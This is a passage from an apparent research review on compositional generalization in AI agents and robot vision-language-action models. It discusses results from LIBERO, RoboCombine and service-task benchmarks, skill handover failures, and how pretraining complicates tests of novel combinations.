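The two smaller models gained about four fifths as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones, and the largest gained 57% as much. The smallest model solved ten more tasks on seen pairs and eight more on unseen pairs, a difference of only two. For the largest model the difference is 18 tasks, but the two groups contain different pairs, and one group may be harder. A model that already solves many tasks also has less room to improve. Rotating the held-out pairs would separate these effects from the effect of practice.

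Some abilities carried over better than others. On tasks graded on whether the agent had looked up the right information, the largest model gained 44 points with seen pairs and 34 with unseen ones. On tasks graded on whether it had left the services in the right state, it gained 30 points with seen pairs and 15 with unseen ones. On these same tasks, the smallest model gained 38 points with seen pairs and none with unseen ones.

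All these pairs were held out only from the CrossEnv training, not from Qwen3's pretraining. Many web pages discuss flights together with hotels, so Qwen3 may already have learned how the two bookings depend on each other. The results still support the claim that training on some pairs helps with others.

Training on single services was less useful. In a separate comparison on outside benchmarks, Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the largest model on single services and another on joined services. In cases that required carrying information from one service to another, the original model did so correctly 6.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the copy trained on single services and 11.7% for the copy trained on joined services. Training on single services therefore seems to have made the model worse at this.

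### A familiar object in another task's place

Many pretrained robots use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, train it further on recordings from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested four pretrained vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks. After fine-tuning, a robot could place cream cheese in a bowl and, as a separate task, move the bowl onto a cabinet. One test was to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. There were 20 such tasks, with ten attempts at each. The models succeeded about 95% of the time on the tasks they were trained on, but none exceeded 21% on the new ones, and π0 reached only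 9%.

The failures might mean that π0 couldn't make the necessary movements, or that it didn't select them when given the new instruction. To find out, Li gave π0 the instruction for one old task and switched partway through to the instruction for another, which raised success to 69%. Li also recorded the network's average internal activity during each old task and gradually shifted its activity from one pattern to the other, which raised success to 83%. (Li adjusted the speed of the shift for one test task, a minor case of tuning on a held-out cell.) π0 could therefore make most of the movements but usually didn't combine them unaided. This was not true of every model. Switching instructions raised success from 15% to 35% for π0-fast but lowered it from 21% to 2% for UniVLA.

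Further tests showed that the models had learned less about objects than their scores suggest. When Li moved the target object somewhere it had never been in training, all four models failed every time. The arm went to the old place and picked up whatever was there. The models also did well when given the wrong object's name, as long as that object had been at the target's location in training, so they were treating a name like "cream cheese" roughly as a label for whatever was in a particular place, such as the middle of the table.

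Since the new tasks kept the old locations, π0 may have recombined two locations rather than an object and a target. Its success with switched instructions is evidence that it can join two familiar movements, but it might not find the cream cheese if the table were rearranged.

A later model, π0.5, does better on the same kind of test. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (Peng, Lu and Peng, 2026) reports success rates of 98.8% and 98.5% on two sets of trained tasks, and 35.5% and 46.6% on the corresponding recombined sets. The improvement over π0 could come from better recombination or from pretraining on more similar tasks, and we can't tell which from these scores.

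Peng and colleagues then used Li's second method to generate 30 to 40 successful demonstrations of each new task, and trained on them. Success rose to 88.2% and 95.6%. This is an efficient way to teach a robot more tasks, but it meant the combinations were no longer held out. Generating demonstrations for only half of them would leave the other half for testing.

*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) describes a LIBERO test with 16 cells, each of which changes only the destination, the object, or the surrounding scene of a training task. Four cells use an object that the robot never handled in the LIBERO training tasks. Keeping these four separate distinguishes tests of new components from tests of new combinations, although even the "unseen" objects may have appeared in pretraining.

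### The handover between two skills

In most of Li's tasks, the robot picks up one object and puts it down once. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) joined two complete skills, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then placing bread in a basket. Robots train on 50 single skills in their simulated benchmark, RoboCombine, and are tested on 19 ordered pairs, with 20 episodes per pair. An episode succeeds only if the robot completes both skills in the right order.

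Zhang and colleagues ran each model in three ways. In the first, the model received the whole instruction at once. In the second, it received one skill at a time in the correct order, and a separate network decided when to switch. The third was the same as the second, except that the simulator supplied the right moment to switch.

| Model | Single skills | Whole instruction | Correct order | Correct order and timing |
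|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If Motus had failed only because it chose the wrong skill or switched at the wrong time, its success rate in the last column should have been roughly 0.89 × 0.89, or 79%. It was under 20%, so most of the failures must have had another cause. In LIBERO, π0's problem was choosing or switching skills, since it did well once Li specified which old task to follow at each stage.

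Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the handover from one skill to the next. In single-skill training, every skill begins with the arm in a standard position, but in a sequence, the second skill begins wherever the first left the arm and the objects. The robot may never have started from that state in training. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch the *start state gap*.

The difficulty depends on the pair of skills and on the model. With the correct order and timing, Motus placed the cup and then the bread in 15 of 20 episodes, but the cup and then a fan in only 2. FastWAM succeeded in 2 episodes with the bread and 15 with the fan. Both models were over 90% reliable at each of the three skills separately.

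The handover can't explain all the failures, because many episodes failed before it. In a follow-up with π0.5, the reported rates imply that the robot completed the first skill in 133 of 380 episodes, or 35%. π0.5 had succeeded at these first skills roughly 80% of the time in single-skill tests. One possible reason is that the scene contains the objects for both skills, so it is unfamiliar from the start.

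The follow-up compared several repairs, all with the correct order and timing:

| Repair | First skill completed | Second completed, given the first | Both completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Train from randomly disturbed starting states | 34% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Return the arm to its standard position between skills | 32% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Train from states near the end of successful skills | 46% | 39.9% | 18.2% |

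Returning the arm to its standard position made the second skill four times as likely to succeed, so the arm's position was a large part of the handover problem. The last repair worked best, and it uses only demonstrations of single skills, so the pairs remain held out. Part of its benefit came before the handover, because the robot also completed the first skill more often.

### Thirteen sequences on a real robot

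Zhang and colleagues also trained a real two-armed robot, controlled by π0.5, on 16 skills such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They tested it on 13 sequences of two to five skills, with five attempts at each. They also trained one version of the policy on four of these sequences. Five others partly overlapped with those four, and the last four had no overlap. The scores measure average progress, so in a two-skill sequence, completing the first skill earns 0.5 and completing both earns 1.

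| Policy | Seen sequences | Partly overlapping | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction, trained on single skills | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Whole instruction, also trained on the seen sequences | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| One skill at a time, correct order | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| One skill at a time, correct order and timing | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Training on whole sequences helped with those sequences and with similar ones, but progress on unseen sequences fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Complete successes, counted separately, followed the same pattern, at 40.0% on seen sequences, 15.0% on partly overlapping ones and 4.4% on unseen ones.

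The unseen sequences were no harder than the "seen" ones. The policies that received one skill at a time had never practised any sequence, and they did best on the unseen set and worst on the "seen" set. One "seen" sequence includes two skills that the robot managed in only 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 attempts when each was tested alone.

The higher scores in the last two rows depend on help from the experimenters, who had already divided each instruction into skills and put them in order. These rows show how well the robot can carry out a new sequence that someone else has planned.

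### What an experimenter can do about pretraining

Invented components make it much easier to be sure that a combination is new. They work best with a control like the one Kim and colleagues used, in which the invented component also appears in a familiar setting. A robotics lab could make an oddly shaped object, give it a made-up name and train the robot to put it on a plate. If the robot fails to put it on a shelf but succeeds with the plate, the object alone can't explain the failure.

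Invented components can also put pretrained models at an unfair disadvantage. Kim and colleagues trained small versions of T5 with different amounts of pretraining, then tested them with new symbols in new positions. Accuracy was 87% with no pretraining, 92% after pretraining on 100 million tokens, and 33% after full pretraining. Full pretraining clearly made it harder for the network to use symbols added afterwards. A low score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence of how the model combines ordinary words.

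In *controlled pretraining*, the experimenter chooses the pretraining data, and so can measure the effect of exposure directly. Kim and colleagues varied only the amount of text. A more direct experiment would pretrain two networks on the same data, except that the test combination would be left out for one of them. Pretraining takes so much computation that this approach is limited to fairly small models. Even Kim and colleagues used the smallest T5 for lack of computing resources.

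Comparing an agent with the model it started from takes fewer resources. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) connected Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that handles images and text, to a pair of robot arms. On a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, the original model's plan had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of scenes, but the model completed only 8.3% of the tasks. After training on 40 simple simulated tasks, none from the benchmark, it completed 74.0%. Its share of correct movement commands rose from 36% to 85%, while its choice of objects, destinations and order stayed the same in more than 90% of scenes.

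The last stage therefore taught the model mainly how to move. The model could already plan for nearly all of the benchmark's goals, so the comparison doesn't show that those goals were new to it. A chess example makes a stronger case for recombination because each component comes from a different stage. The trained model looked at a real chessboard, found a checkmate in one move and moved the piece. It can only have learned chess in pretraining, and it learned to control the arms on simulated tasks that had nothing to do with chess. Pikus and colleagues designed their own interface to the arms, so the pretraining data are very unlikely to have included chess moves made through it. But they present the checkmate as an illustration and give no success rate.

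Experimenters can also create new combinations after the model's training has ended. This rules out exposure to the exact task but not to similar ones. Yu and colleagues generated their service tasks in 2026, after the release of Qwen3, but travel planning was not new to the model. Arbitrary rules avoid this problem better. In the door rooms, the experimenter could decide at random which of several coloured levers opens the door and which way each floor pattern pushes the agent. The agent would learn about levers and floors in separate rooms, then be tested on a new pairing of the two. Pretraining might help the agent explore, but it would still have to learn from the rooms which lever to pull. Later models may be trained on the rules once they are published, so the experimenter would need to draw new ones for each generation of models.
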